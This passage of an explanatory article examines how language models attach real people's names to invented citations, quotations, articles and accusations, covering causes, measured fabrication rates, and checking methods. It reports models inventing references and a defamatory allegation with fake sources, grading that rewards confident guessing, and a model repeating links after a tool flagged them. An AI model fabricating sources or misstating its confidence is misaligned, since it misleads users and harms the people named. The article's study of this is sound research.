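# Harms to real people when AI models attach their names to fabricated work

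## What it means to attach a real name to fabricated work

A language model is a computer system that learns from large amounts of text and writes by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. People use them to find sources, draft articles and look up other people, and in each of these uses a model will sometimes attach a real person's name to something that person never wrote, said or did. The reference below shows the pattern. It is an invention, constructed for illustration:

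> Turing, A. M. (1952). Can a machine give evidence? *Mind*, 74, 211–229. DOI 10.1093/mind/LXXIV.999.211

Alan Turing was a real mathematician, and *Mind* is a real philosophy journal that published his best-known paper on machine intelligence in 1950. But Turing wrote no paper with this title, and volume 74 of *Mind* came out in 1965, eleven years after he died. The DOI, the string of characters at the end of the citation, begins like the journal's genuine DOIs but leads to no article.

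Models can fabricate references whose details are real or plausible. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, annotated an example that an AI system generated during a 2025 study of mental-health literature. The article does not exist, but the listed first author has published on the kind of therapy named in the title, and the listed co-authors have published with her. The volume number fits the year, and the page numbers fit the volume.

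Researchers call this a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as true. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, compares a language model to phone autocomplete, which may fill a gap with a made-up name or date because the word fits the sentence. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes hallucinations to training, which favours fluent and plausible text over accuracy.

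A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent label made of a prefix and a suffix separated by a slash; the DOI Foundation's *The Identifier* gives 10.1000/182 as an example. Entering a DOI in a browser normally resolves it, meaning that it takes the reader to the publication's page. A DOI that resolves shows that somebody registered an object under that label, but not that the person named on the object wrote it, and the link may lead to a different work. Ansari studied 100 invented references from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. A valid identifier belonging to another paper was the main fault in 4 of them and a secondary fault in 29.

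A citation database, such as Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex, is an index of publications and the references between them. Researchers use these databases to find earlier work, and investigators use them to check whether a reference is real. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, then searched Google Scholar for any they had not found. An unmatched reference is one that such a search fails to find. It may still be real, because the work may exist outside the databases or a formatting error may have defeated the search. Both problems existed before chatbots, so Zhao and colleagues count only the rise in unmatched references above the earlier level as hallucinated. This gives an estimate for a whole literature but can't show whether any particular reference is invented.

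Deciding whether a single reference is fabricated takes more work. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, began with 904 references that seemed to cite venues in that field but had not been automatically linked to a publication record. A further search found no matching title for 239 of them. The researchers counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches also failed and the entry contained verifiably made-up details.

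### Four forms

False attribution means crediting a real person with a fabricated paper, book, article, quotation or court opinion. The "named person" is the person credited. A closely related harm occurs when a model invents an accusation and then invents evidence for it.

- An invented citation is a reference to a publication that does not exist. One reference in Ansari's sample credits a 2023 article on the inner workings of language models to "Nanda, N.", apparently the researcher Neel Nanda, who wrote similar articles that year but none with that title.
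- An invented quotation puts words in quotation marks that the named person never said or wrote. Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* contained one from the journalist Kara Swisher, as Rosenbaum (2026) acknowledges in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*.
- A whole article or book can appear under the name of someone who had no part in it. Spinellis (2025), in *False authorship*, describes finding his name on a business-strategy article that he had neither written nor submitted.
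- A false factual claim about a person can come with invented sources. Google's model Gemma made up a sexual-assault allegation against the US senator Marsha Blackburn and supplied links to fake news articles in support, by her account in Fortune (2025).

A made-up court opinion credited to a real judge is a form of invented citation, and may also contain invented quotations. A false factual claim differs from the other forms because the real person is its subject, not its supposed author or speaker. It is also the form closest to the classic defamation suit. The invented sources make checking seem unnecessary, as *Mind* does in the Turing reference, but clicking on them exposes the fabrication. In a letter her office sent to Google, Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote that the links led to error pages and unrelated articles.

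### Errors that resemble false attribution

Scholars got references wrong long before language models. Naddaf and Quill mention misspelt names and mistakes in the year, the journal title or the DOI. There is no agreed line between such errors and hallucinations, and the same reference can count as a hallucination under one definition but not another.

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, offer the most formal one. They break a reference into five fields and compare each with an authoritative record:

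S = c(title) × c(authors) × c(identifier) × c(venue) × c(year)

Each c is 1 if the field matches the record and 0 if it does not. Because the terms are multiplied, a single 0 makes S 0, and the reference counts as fake. Titles must match strictly, but author names may vary in the usual ways, and year and venue may differ between a preprint (a version posted before formal publication) and the final paper. Differences in capitalization and missing page numbers do not matter.

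Shi and colleagues count omitting a legitimate author as a type of hallucination. *Testing Our Foundations* treats a reference with omitted authors as merely incomplete if the other details are correct and a reader can identify the work. Zhao and colleagues look only for titles that do not exist, so the author list does not affect their test.

None of these rules quite fits the named person's situation. Ansari gives the example of a reference that cites a real paper on machine reasoning but omits two of its authors and adds someone who did not write it. Counts based on titles will miss cases like this because the title is real, even though the added researcher is credited with other people's work. The stricter rule catches them, but it also counts references that leave off a name and credit nobody falsely.

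*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates references to papers that do not exist from references to real papers with corrupted details. A corrupted reference is usually the milder problem for the person named, since the credit may still go to someone who earned it. The evidence conflicts on which type is more common. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of several models, classed only 6.0% of hallucinated citations as outright fabrications, 58.3% as "probable real" and another 31% as near misses. Ansari, however, classed 66 of his 100 as total fabrications, with authors, title and identifiers all made up.

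A difference between the two samples may explain much of this. Ansari's sample came from GPTZero, a detection company whose tool flags references it cannot verify. Human checkers then confirmed each reference in the sample as a probable hallucination. This procedure probably favours pure inventions over slightly altered versions of real papers. Ansari also classified all the references alone.

A distorted citation credits a real publication with something it does not say. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a short 1980 letter which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics. Later writers often cited it as evidence that opioids are not addictive, and fewer than a fifth of the citations examined in a 2017 analysis acknowledged that the letter covered only hospital patients.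 These writers named the right authors but misreported their findings, and they did so without AI.

Some fabricated work is attributed to invented people. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that language models reuse a few stock names when they make up experts, and that Claude often paired "Elena Vasquez" with "Marcus Chen". On Zenodo, a public research repository, they identified 1,655 records in nonexistent journals with made-up authors of this kind, all with genuine DOIs. They note that there are real people named Elena Vasquez, but they found none working in the stated field at the stated institution, so the record doesn't misrepresent any particular person.

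The practice can harm a real organisation even when the people named are invented. In June 2026, Josh Richman wrote on Techdirt that a news site had, within two months, quoted five supposed staff members of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, as experts. None of the five exists, but readers of the site would take the quotations as the foundation's views.

### Accident and design

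A false attribution can reach the public because someone trusted a model's output, or because someone wanted the name there.

An author in a hurry may ask a chatbot to tidy a reference list and, as Naddaf and Quill describe, not notice that it has reworded titles, changed DOIs or added entries. Rosenbaum used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language. He reports that dead links and false DOIs were easy to catch, but some of the errors that read smoothly survived five editorial rounds. Twenty-six quotations later failed scrutiny. His account of how the errors arose calls for some caution because he is defending his own book, though he accepts responsibility for missing them. A written policy does not always prevent such errors. In its *Editor's Note* (2026), Ars Technica retracted an article containing AI-generated quotations attributed to someone who never said them,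 and conceded that publishing them had broken its own rules.

Someone who adds a fabricated reference may not have used a chatbot. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a nonexistent paper that has an entry in Google Scholar, and a careful author could copy the entry in good faith.

When a whole article appears under a stranger's name, the usual explanation is that someone did it deliberately. This typically happens in predatory journals, which collect fees from authors without providing the checks they are supposed to pay for. The journal that used Spinellis's name charges $500 an article. Its first five articles all carried the names of academics at established universities. Two of the people it named as authors had died several years before the articles came out, and many of the contact addresses were wrong. Carelessness alone is a poor explanation for new articles under dead professors'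 names. Spinellis hypothesizes that famous affiliations make the journal more credible to paying customers, and Dominy (2026), in *Identity Theft in Academia*, likewise describes these papers as an advertising tool. Such journals also use real scientists' names as editors. When a fake paper appeared in April 2026 under the name of the cardiologist Eric Topol, two other scientists found themselves listed as its editors.

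Selling books under a real writer's name is a more direct way to profit from it. Quartz reported that in August 2023 the writer Jane Friedman found more books on Amazon that falsely bore her name than books she had written. She suspected that AI had produced the fake ones. A company could profit in the same way from software that presents generated text as a real expert's work or advice.

One part of a fabrication can also be deliberate when another is not. Whoever uploaded the Zenodo records backdated them on purpose. The uploader entered publication years from 2020 to 2023, but DataCite, the agency that registers Zenodo's DOIs, logged 99% of the registrations in March and April 2026. The author names look much more like a model's defaults that nobody changed than a deliberate choice.

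### The parties in the chain

Six parties can contribute to a false attribution or be affected by it. The developer trains the model or offers it to the public. The user asks for text and decides what to do with it. A publisher makes the text public, an index lists it, and a reader relies on it. The sixth party is the person whose name is attached to the text.

A paper on carbon emissions in dentistry, published in the *International Dental Journal*, credited the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac with a *Nature* article he did not recognise. The article's title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. The research team had used OpenAI's ChatGPT to help find references. Cabanac learned of the citation from an automatic Google Scholar alert. One author said the team had checked its references and that the corrupted one slipped in during drafting. Cabanac reported the problem in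 January 2026, and the journal corrected the paper in March.

The chain is often shorter. A predatory journal that generates its own articles is both the user and the publisher. When someone asks a chatbot about a neighbour and believes the answer, the user is also the reader, and no publisher or index is involved.

In nearly every case, the named person takes no part in the exchange, and nobody has a routine duty to tell them about it. Cabanac found out through a database alert. Spinellis learned of the article under his name from a colleague who, according to Dominy, wrote to him in September 2024, about nine months after it appeared. Topol has more than a million followers on social media, and the paper under his name disappeared within hours after he raised the alarm. A researcher with no alerts and few followers might never hear of a fabricated paper under their name. A false answer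 in a private chat is even harder to discover, because the user and the developer may have the only records of it.

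## Why language models credit real people with invented work

When someone asks a language model without a search tool for sources, it writes each reference one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the request and the tokens already written, without looking anything up. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes such references as combinations of elements that often occur together in a field's literature, such as the surname "Vaswani", the conference NeurIPS and some technical vocabulary. References follow a rigid format that a model reproduces easily, so the result looks finished whether or not the work exists.

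### Filling in the fields

The invented Turing reference can serve as an example. Suppose a user asks for an early paper on whether a machine could testify in court. The author's name comes first, and "Turing" is likely because so much writing about early machine intelligence mentions him. The year has to suit Turing, and 1952 does. Given the topic, the author and the year, a title in the form of a question is likely. By the time the model reaches the journal, *Mind* is the obvious candidate. The probability of the whole reference is a product:

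P(reference) = P(author | request) × P(year | request, author) × P(title | request, author, year) × P(journal | request, author, year, title) × …

The bar means "given". Each factor can be high even if nobody ever wrote the paper, because no factor measures whether the paper exists.

The last fields are harder to guess. A DOI is nearly arbitrary, so a model that has not memorised the right one can only produce a string in the right format. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that one model gave the exact title of a published cardiovascular study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper.

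Their experiment also shows which parts of a reference models get wrong most often. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it. In 7,581 responses, the title belonged to a real paper and at least one identifier led to it. The journal was right in 97.1% of these and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7% of those whose authorship they could check. When the list was wrong, the model had typically given the correct first author and made up the coauthors. This may be because running text usually names only the first author, followed by "et al.", so that name appears in training data far more often than the others. The real coauthors lose credit for their work, and if a made-up name belongs to a working researcher, that person gains credit for a paper they had nothing to do with.

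The models do not seem to be copying fabricated references already in circulation. Fifty of the 69 passages contained a fabricated reference when first published, but the titles the models generated bore little resemblance to those fabrications (mean similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the identifiers almost never matched.

Once a model has written a false reference, that reference becomes part of the text the model uses to generate later tokens. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) held three-turn conversations with a range of models and found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared in later turns. A user who sees the same source twice may take the repetition as confirmation.

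### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of them searched the web. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek's chatbot answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from MIT in 2007. Kalai actually wrote "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. All three invented titles would suit a researcher in his field.

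The paper traces such errors to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate the text of a very large corpus. A pretrained model (a "base model") assigns a probability to any statement, so it can double as a crude truth-tester: count a statement as valid if its probability exceeds a fixed threshold, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model which sorts statements badly must also generate falsehoods:

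generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible errors. There are usually many more plausible errors than valid statements, so the fraction is small. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that those statements make up. Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero.

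A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a birthday that was missing from its training text. To estimate how many such facts a model has missed, Kalai and colleagues adapt a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing. The chance that the next observation will be something new is roughly the share of observations so far that occurred exactly once. If 20 of the 100 sightings in a birdwatcher's log are of species seen only once, the next sighting has about a 20% chance of being a new species. By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

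The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts some corrections:

error ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The share of facts seen once is s, the number of training examples is N, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for a birthday). If s is 0.20 and N is 100 million, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so the model errs on at least 18% of birthdays, less δ. With only a million examples, the third term grows to about 0.12 and the guaranteed error falls to 8%. Kalai and colleagues show that a well-calibrated model can reduce its error to roughly s, so for large corpora the bound is close to the error such a model can achieve.

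The theorem assumes that the right answers are random and unrelated to each other, which suits birthdays better than references, because a scholar's papers share a vocabulary and a set of coauthors. Still, the prediction that rare facts produce more errors holds for references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reviews a study of GPT-4o that found fabrication rates of 6% for references on major depression and 28% to 29% for those on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

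The bound also does not show that every chatbot must hallucinate. A system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise responds "I don't know" never makes a false statement. The bound allows this because the system is badly calibrated, which makes its δ large. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

*Innovation: An Almost Characterization of Hallucination* (2026) points out that the 2024 framework behind this work, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, counts a statement as a fact if the distribution of training documents contains it, and has no other notion of truth. By that definition, a reference to a real paper missing from those documents would be a hallucination, and an invented reference that appeared in them would be a fact. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors and assumes that the training text contains no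 errors. Real training text contains many, and Kalai and colleagues expect this to raise error rates above their bound.

### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

After pretraining, developers train the model further to behave as an assistant, partly to reduce falsehoods. This stage, called post-training, helps, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models work against it. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but its rubric might still score that answer below a fair one containing a hallucination.

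Under that kind of grading, a guess can only help. If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the second will score higher because some of its guesses will be right. Developers who select models for high scores therefore select for guessing. Telling a model to answer only if it knows may not be enough to undo this. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3 that instruction and asked for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

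Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p − t, which is positive only when p is greater than t, so guessing raises the expected score only above the stated threshold. The table shows the result for three levels of confidence.

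| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at p = 0.3 | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(The paper prints a cost of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

Ordinary grading rewards a model for guessing a dissertation title when it has a 30% chance of being right, although seven times in ten it will credit the scholar with something they did not write. At t = 0.5, the same guess loses points on average. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under this rule, so its effect on invented references is unknown. They also concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The difficulty is greater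 with false attribution, because much of the harm falls on someone who is not a user.

Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI. In a summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, the company acknowledges that GPT-5 still hallucinates, though significantly less than earlier models.

### What a familiar name does inside a model

The statistical account explains why a model can give wrong answers, but not why the same model declines to name a paper by one researcher and invents an answer for another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the cause inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They broke down its internal activity into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features strengthen or suppress others.

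Researchers tested a language model with an unfamiliar name. As a plain text predictor, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", but as a chatbot it replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. The researchers found that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in the chatbot. A well-known name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

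The same switch seems to explain a false attribution. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it answered that it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name had activated some of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Michael Jordan's did. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too. His name was familiar enough to trigger an answer, but the model lacked the fact, so it produced the most plausible title. That title was real, but the same mechanism could produce an invented one.

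In an experiment, Fan and colleagues asked several models 350 short questions, including some about research papers with fewer than 50 citations and some about papers that do not exist. The models were more likely to decline when the paper was fictitious and more likely to guess wrongly when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves enough of a trace in the training text to make a guess worthwhile, whereas a fictitious one leaves none. If so, the people most at risk of being credited with invented work are those who appear in the training text, but only rarely.

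Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge limits to their explanation. They had to activate the features much more strongly than normal to change the model's output, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to answer a question about Michael Jordan. Their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Later work has supported the finding in some models and contradicted it in another. Ferrando and colleagues reported in 2025 that features for known people and things suppress refusals in Google's Gemma 2. But Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found the opposite in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. He asked it 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after its training data ended. It declined 147 times, always on questions about later events, nearly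 all of which mention a year. It never declined an obscure question about the earlier period, although it got two thirds of those wrong. He also searched 32,768 features and found several that mark a refusal but none that marks a wrong answer. Kazei concludes that this model answers by default and refuses only as an exception, apparently because of the date in the question.

Meta's Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude and Gemma, so the arrangement probably depends on how each developer does post-training. Kazei's models are far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, and his questions concern science, history, culture and cinema, not authorship. His result makes it risky to assume that other models work like Claude 3.5 Haiku, though it doesn't overturn the account of that model. In a model like Qwen3-1.7B, being unknown would not protect a researcher from being credited with invented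 work.

### Rates measured in the laboratory

Zhao and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in which between 19.9% and 91.4% of generated citations were hallucinated. These early rates vary so widely that they are now mainly of historical interest. Newer measurements also vary widely, but they show more clearly what the rate depends on.

In the largest of these studies, Xu and colleagues had 13 models generate 375,440 citations across 40 fields of computer science. The share of invalid citations ranged from 14.23% for the best model to 94.93% for the worst. They checked only titles, so a real title with the wrong authors passed. They counted a citation as invalid if no title they could find was at least 90% similar.

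Topaz and colleagues tested newer models, released up to May 2026, and checked more of the reference. They gave each model a biomedical passage with a placeholder where a reference had been and asked for the complete reference, including title, authors, journal, year and an identifier. The models could not search the web. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% had a title that matched nothing in four indexes. The rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. For the five models first released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%, and 31.8% of their responses were right in every field.

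Finding a real paper and naming its authors turned out to be separate abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a real paper with a working identifier about equally often, in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses. Among the responses that could be scored on authorship, Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7%, GPT-5.5 in 68.4%, and Sonnet in 28.7%.

These rates may overstate what an ordinary user would see. Most of the passages had already been given a fabricated reference once, so they may be unusually hard to source, and the prompt required every field. Nobody checked the output before the researchers counted it, which is why Zhao and colleagues treat laboratory rates as an upper bound. Their own estimates for published papers and preprints are below 2% of references.

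The number of names a model misuses also depends on how often it cites, not just on the share of its citations that are fake. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from 2025 and 2026, all without internet access. The newer DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models cited far more than their predecessors. Fabricated references per response increased in all four pairs of old and new models, several-fold in three of them, even where the share of citations that were fake did not increase. The researchers conjecture that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they retrieve, so the models keep citing when the tool is missing and make up the references. They have not tested this, but the same shift appeared in three separate model families, which is some evidence for it.

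### What web search changes

A model with a search tool can copy a reference from a page it has retrieved instead of composing one. Fan and colleagues measured the difference using research questions based on the abstracts of real papers. They told the models to cite a source for every factual claim, then checked up to 1,500 claims per model to see whether the cited source existed as described and whether it supported the claim.

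| Model | Reference failed | Source did not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed about four fifths of the failed references. Of the remedies with published measurements, it does the most to reduce wholly invented works. It did much less to reduce claims that the source does not support, each of which credits a real author with something they did not say. The second column is somewhat less certain than the first, because the automated judge that made the decisions agreed with human annotators on 97.0% of references but on only 87.9% of questions about content. The benefit also varied by subject. GPT-5.2-thinking did no better with search on legal questions, where 35.6% of its claims failed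 one test or the other, compared with 33.5% without search.

Some of the remaining errors occur because retrieval fails. The search may return nothing useful, or the model may find the right paper but be unable to read it. Fan and colleagues note that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. The model is then asked for details when it has only a title and perhaps an abstract. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing.

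*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that connecting a model to a bibliographic database does not solve the problem, because the model may fabricate or corrupt the data while it processes the results. The model still writes out the reference token by token, so it can put one paper's authors beside another paper's title.

Links to nonexistent web pages give a rough idea of how often models invent sources. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, collected the links that ten systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave in response to research queries. Between 3% and 13% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages, so the pages had probably never existed. These figures are estimates, because a real page that the archive never captured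 would also count as invented.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst rate, 13.3%, in its "deep research" mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report. Rao and colleagues suspect that such systems blend the patterns of several retrieved web addresses into a new one. But OpenAI's deep research system had a rate of only 3.5%, so long reports need not have this fault. OpenAI's system may cite only pages it has visited, but outsiders cannot check this.

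A model can misquote an article even after retrieving it. It may paraphrase the article and put the paraphrase in quotation marks, since nothing in ordinary text generation forces the words to match. Rao and colleagues found quoted passages that did not appear on the cited page, but did not count them. Fan and colleagues give an example of a model misstating a source without quoting it. The model cited the right paper for SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, but claimed that the test covers time-sensitive facts. The paper requires answers that do not change over time. If the model had put its claim in quotation marks, it would have invented a quotation from the paper's authors.

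### Training models to decline

A model that cannot find or recall a source can decline to give one, and Kazei's comparison of small models offers some evidence that training can make models do this. Meta says that post-training for Llama 3 includes a stage that finds questions the model answers confidently and wrongly, and generates refusals for them. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma mention nothing similar. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly, while Qwen3-1.7B declined about a third. The two models answered nearly the same share of all questions correctly, so Llama's refusals do not seem to have reduced its correct answers much. However, the models differ in many other ways, and Kazei did not isolate the effect of the refusal stage.

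For references, the clearest case is Claude Opus 4.8, which declined 52.1% of the requests from Topaz and colleagues on the grounds that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. Its fabrication rate was 10.2% across all requests, the lowest of the 26 models, but 21.3% among those it answered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a fabrication rate of 13.0% and declined fewer than 3% of requests. Per hundred requests, Opus therefore declined about fifty more than Sonnet and fabricated about three fewer. The comparison is rough because the models did not all receive the same mix of prompts, but it suggests that Opus declined many requests that would not have led to a fabrication.

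Whether that trade is good depends on whose interests count. A user who wants references loses a great deal of help when the model declines, but a person whose name might appear on an invented paper loses nothing and would prefer the lower total. Declining is still unusual. Apart from Opus 4.8, only Claude Haiku 4.5 did so with any frequency, at 14.9%.

More reasoning before answering sometimes helps. When Fan and colleagues asked short questions about obscure works, GPT-5.2 declined to answer significantly more often with its reasoning mode on than off. DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

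### Checking references before the user sees them

A system can also test its references before it displays them. Rao and colleagues built a small tool that checks whether a web address is live, dead or probably invented, and let three models use it while answering 435 questions. The share of links that did not work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also gives 1.8% as the share of GPT-5.1's final links that were invented, which is hard to reconcile with 0.6%, but either figure is a large drop. The tool could not classify between 10% and 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits.

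The model also has to act on the tool's result. In a preliminary trial with the much smaller GPT-5-nano, 7.5% of links still failed at the end. The model called the tool, received the warning and proposed the same addresses again, sometimes through as many as 14 rounds of correction.

A check that protects the person named has to compare the authors and title with a bibliographic record, because a working link does not show who wrote the work. Tools for this exist, but they miss many fake references. Shi and colleagues tested GPTZero's checker on references they knew to be fake. It caught 1,809 of the 2,500 they had generated by altering real references and 338 of the 467 they had collected from actual manuscripts, about 72% of each set.

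Researchers can also check a reference without a database by asking the model that produced it indirect questions about it several times and comparing the answers. If the paper is invented, the details tend to differ each time. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* reports that this method reduces false discoveries by 20% to 30%, much less than search does.

Topaz and colleagues recommend having the model identify the paper and a database supply the full record, including every author. They did not test this, but in 42.9% of all responses in their data, the title belonged to a real paper, so a lookup could have replaced whatever authors the model had listed. In another 55.4% there was no such paper, and the system would have had to return no reference.

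## How many invented references are published and whose names they carry

Several groups have searched published papers and preprints for invented references. Their results differ widely, mainly because they checked different references and defined "invented" differently.

Zhao and colleagues ran the largest search, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, which holds preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science; bioRxiv, which holds biology preprints; SSRN, which holds working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities; and PubMed Central, which holds biomedical journal articles. The researchers used a random 10% sample of PubMed Central, excluding preprints.

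### Counting the rise in unmatched references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, explain how they decided whether a cited work exists. They excluded the 18.2% of references without a title. For each remaining reference, they retrieved the 20 most similar titles from a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Two titles matched if they differed by at most three characters, if the longer one began or ended with the shorter, or if the difference was at most a tenth of their combined length.

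This step matched 95.1% of references. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then removed citations of news articles and other non-academic sources, and re-read titles that the software had extracted badly, which left 1.54% unmatched. In the last step, a reference passed if Google Scholar had a record of the paper, or if at least three records cited the same title. An invented reference that three papers have copied therefore counts as real. The researchers chose lenient rules so that mistakes would tend to lower their estimate.

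To separate inventions from real works that fail all these steps, Zhao and colleagues fitted a regression:

U = a + ε(month) + v(venue) + error

U is 1 for an unmatched reference and 0 for a matched one. The venue term accounts for lasting differences between the journals and conferences that papers cite, some of which the databases cover poorly. The monthly term, ε, is how much the chance that a reference is unmatched has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If 0.3% of references had no match in that month and 0.7% had none in a later month, ε is 0.4 percentage points, and the method treats 0.4% of the later month's references as hallucinated.

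The table gives the results for August 2025.

| Collection | Papers checked, 2020–2025 | Hallucinated references | One reference in | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 256 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 476 | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 52 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 0.27% | 370 | 8,140 |

At SSRN's rate, a paper with 52 references would contain one invented reference on average. The monthly number for PubMed Central must be for the whole collection, because the 10% sample has only about 270,000 references a month, and 0.27% of that is roughly 700.

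To estimate the total for 2025, the researchers fitted an exponential curve to the monthly counts and extended it to December. This gave 146,932 hallucinated references in the four collections. The counts for the final months, which are the highest of the year, are projections.

The method assumes that ordinary matching failures stayed at their 2022 level. If databases were slow to index the newest papers, more real references would go unmatched and the estimate would be too high. In a manual check, eight students searched the web, without using language models, for 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025. The share they judged not to exist agreed with the regression in all four collections, though with samples of 100 the margin of error is up to about ten percentage points either way.

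Other features of the method make the estimate too low. The method leaves out references without titles, which are the norm in some fields, and it accepts any reference with a real title, even if the authors listed are wrong.

The evidence linking invented references to language models is strong but circumstantial. On arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44). The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the arrival of AI search and research assistants that compile citations automatically. Search lowered the rate of invented references in laboratory tests, but the total can still rise if far more authors let a model assemble their bibliographies.

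The increase is spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few wholly fabricated ones. The share of arXiv papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1. Most invented references appear alongside genuine ones, and moderators and peer reviewers miss most of them.

### A much lower count for medical papers

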